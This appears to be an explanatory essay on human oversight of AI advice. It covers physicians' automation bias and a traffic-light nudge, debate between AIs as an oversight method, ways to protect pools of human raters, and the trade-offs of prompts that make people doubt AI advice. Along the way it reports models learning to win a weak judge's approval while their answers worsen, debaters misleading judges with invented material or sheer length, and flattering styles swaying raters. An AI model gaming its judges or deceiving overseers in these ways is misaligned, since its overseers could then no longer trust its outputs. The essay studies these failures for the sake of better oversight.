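Qazi and colleagues had found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), they tested a possible remedy. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

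According to the trial's registration, the light's colour depended on how confident Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point loss in the same researchers' earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The score averages all six cases, so the gain could come from rejecting bad advice, following good advice more often, or both. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

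The traffic light is itself an AI signal, and physicians may trust it too much. A green light on a wrong recommendation would give them another reason to accept it. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw a wrong verdict with a confidence score did worse than unaided raters. The three models are also not fully independent of the adviser, since one is the adviser itself, GPT-5.1, and models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes.

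Planted errors probably make the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. A model may spot a mistake that researchers inserted into a recommendation but miss one it would have made itself. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own.

### Two AIs that argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI judges who is right. Whichever answer the judge favors, one of the AIs gives the judge reasons to reconsider. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

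Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested both with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, who argued about a short story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

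Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AIs made human judges more accurate. They had GPT-4-Turbo write several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. The human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters raised the judges' accuracy, whereas a more persuasive single adviser, with no opponent to answer it, lowered it.

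These results depend on the judge lacking information that the debaters have. The debaters in both studies had read the story and could show the judge quotations marked as genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results without this information gap as more mixed. Someone reviewing a long program may have all the code and still not understand it, so she needs explanations more than quotations.

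Experiments since 2025 have tested judges on more than hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about it before and after a GPT-4o debate or advice from a single GPT-4o adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). People with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

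But an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for judging debate. The results of Rahman and colleagues imply that people reached the right answer in 84% of sessions where the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% where it argued for a falsehood. At those rates, people would be more accurate with a single adviser than with debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time, but they would still accept most of its mistakes. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, as is often the case with a new model.

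In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, with no hidden text to draw on. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower.

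There is also evidence against the assumption that lying is harder. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who began with low confidence. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth. Each person talked with only one AI, so no opponent could expose the falsehoods. The result is still relevant because unsure overseers are the ones who most need debate to work.

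Developers could also use debate during training. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker AI judge providing the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to win the judge's approval while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for longer and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. The study had no human judges, but people also tend to take length as a sign of quality.

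Debate may not keep up with more capable AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares four oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate is also slow, with sessions in the COVID-19 study taking about 11 minutes per claim. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing people two opposed write-ups removed the AI's help along with its harm, so simply presenting both sides isn't enough.

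### Protecting a pool of raters

Developers can also easily hide which model wrote an answer, so that the model's reputation doesn't affect its score. Chatbot Arena, for example, reveals the models' names only after people vote. The evidence that this helps is indirect. West Point cadets switched answers more often when researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and a famous model's name might have a similar effect on raters. Raters can still see a confident or flattering style, and experienced raters may recognise the model from it.

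Planted items with known answers can show whether raters are still exercising judgement, and researchers have used them with both annotators and people who approve AI actions. But the test questions in Schroeder and colleagues' study did not reveal the influence of GPT-4's suggestions, probably because questions with widely agreed answers are too easy. To detect deference, a planted item needs a convincing but wrong AI verdict and an answer that experts have already established.

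This kind of checking requires many ratings. Twenty planted items measure how often a rater resists wrong verdicts only to within about 20 percentage points either way. If one item in twenty is planted, she has to rate 400 items to get even that estimate. Planting a larger share would reduce that number, but she might start to expect errors and become more careful than usual. These studies used planted items to measure judgement, so using them to make raters less deferential is still a proposal on this evidence.

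Keeping raters apart prevents them from copying one another. Carro and colleagues tested both group discussion and voting with people judging AI debates. When some judges discussed their answers in small groups with a neutral coordinator, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A majority vote of separate judgements was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Individual judges averaged about 61%, so voting added little, and a developer has to pay several people for each item. Separation also can't make raters independent if they have all seen the same AI verdict.

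Statistical correction leaves the raters alone and adjusts their scores afterwards. It extends the formula that links scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + γ(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s measures a feature of style, such as length, and γ measures how strongly raters favour it. Developers estimate both parts from the ratings and then use only r, the score with the effect of style removed. In the earlier invented example, raters in effect gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 for an assertive one. A perfect correction would put a correct but hedged answer one point ahead of a wrong but assertive one, instead of half a point behind.

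Chatbot Arena has applied this kind of correction for length and formatting to real votes. But the formula doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for the useful detail that made an answer long, so it may penalise good answers. It also corrects only for features that someone has measured. Length is easy to measure, but detecting when a model wrongly agrees with a user requires knowing that the user was wrong. The corrected ranking may not be more accurate, and checking it requires answers whose quality is known independently.

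### More caught errors, more rejected good advice

Steps that make people resist bad advice often make them reject good advice too. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both effects in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 online workers to solve law-school reasoning questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the reasoning questions was wrong about half the time.

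One group of participants saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted. A fourth saw hints that led to the answer without stating it.

| Version of the advice | Reasoning: used good advice | Reasoning: resisted bad advice | Estimation: used good advice | Estimation: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
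| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Hints without the answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

In the estimation columns, any move towards the advice counts as using it. The rates resemble RAIR and RSR, although "resisted bad advice" also includes people whose first answer was wrong.

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between using good advice and resisting bad advice, and only on the reasoning task. That result comes from just two questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see constantly. Hints produced the clearest trade-off. In the estimation task, people resisted far more bad advice but also used much less good advice, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer. Participants found all three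 modified versions less helpful than plain advice.

For a yes-or-no task, the effect on total accuracy is

change in accuracy = W × (rise in RSR) − R × (fall in RAIR)

where W is the share of all items on which the rater is right at first and the AI is wrong, and R is the share on which the rater is wrong at first and the AI is right. Suppose that replacing plain advice with hints changes a rater's RAIR from 91% to 67% and her RSR from 15% to 43%, as in the estimation task. The table shows what happens to 100 items with a strong AI and with a weak one, if her errors and the AI's are independent.

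| | Rater 75% accurate, AI 88% | Rater 70% accurate, AI 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy with plain advice | 87.4% | 62.6% |
| Total accuracy with hints | 84.6% | 66.1% |
| AI mistakes caught with plain advice | 1.4 of 12 | 4.2 of 40 |
| AI mistakes caught with hints | 3.9 of 12 | 12.0 of 40 |

Hints help the rater catch nearly three times as many mistakes, whether the AI is strong or weak. With the strong AI, her total accuracy still falls by almost three points because she also rejects more of its correct answers. With the weak AI, her total accuracy rises by 3.5 points but stays below the 70% she would reach with no AI. For a rater who is right 75% of the time, hints raise total accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 78% of the time.

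Total accuracy counts all mistakes equally. With the strong AI, hints lead the rater to catch about 2.5 more of its mistakes and wrongly overrule about 5.3 more of its correct answers. The hints are worth using if missing a mistake is more than about twice as bad as overruling a correct answer. That is probably true for someone approving commands that could delete a customer's records, but not for someone labelling ordinary training data, where either error leaves one wrong label.
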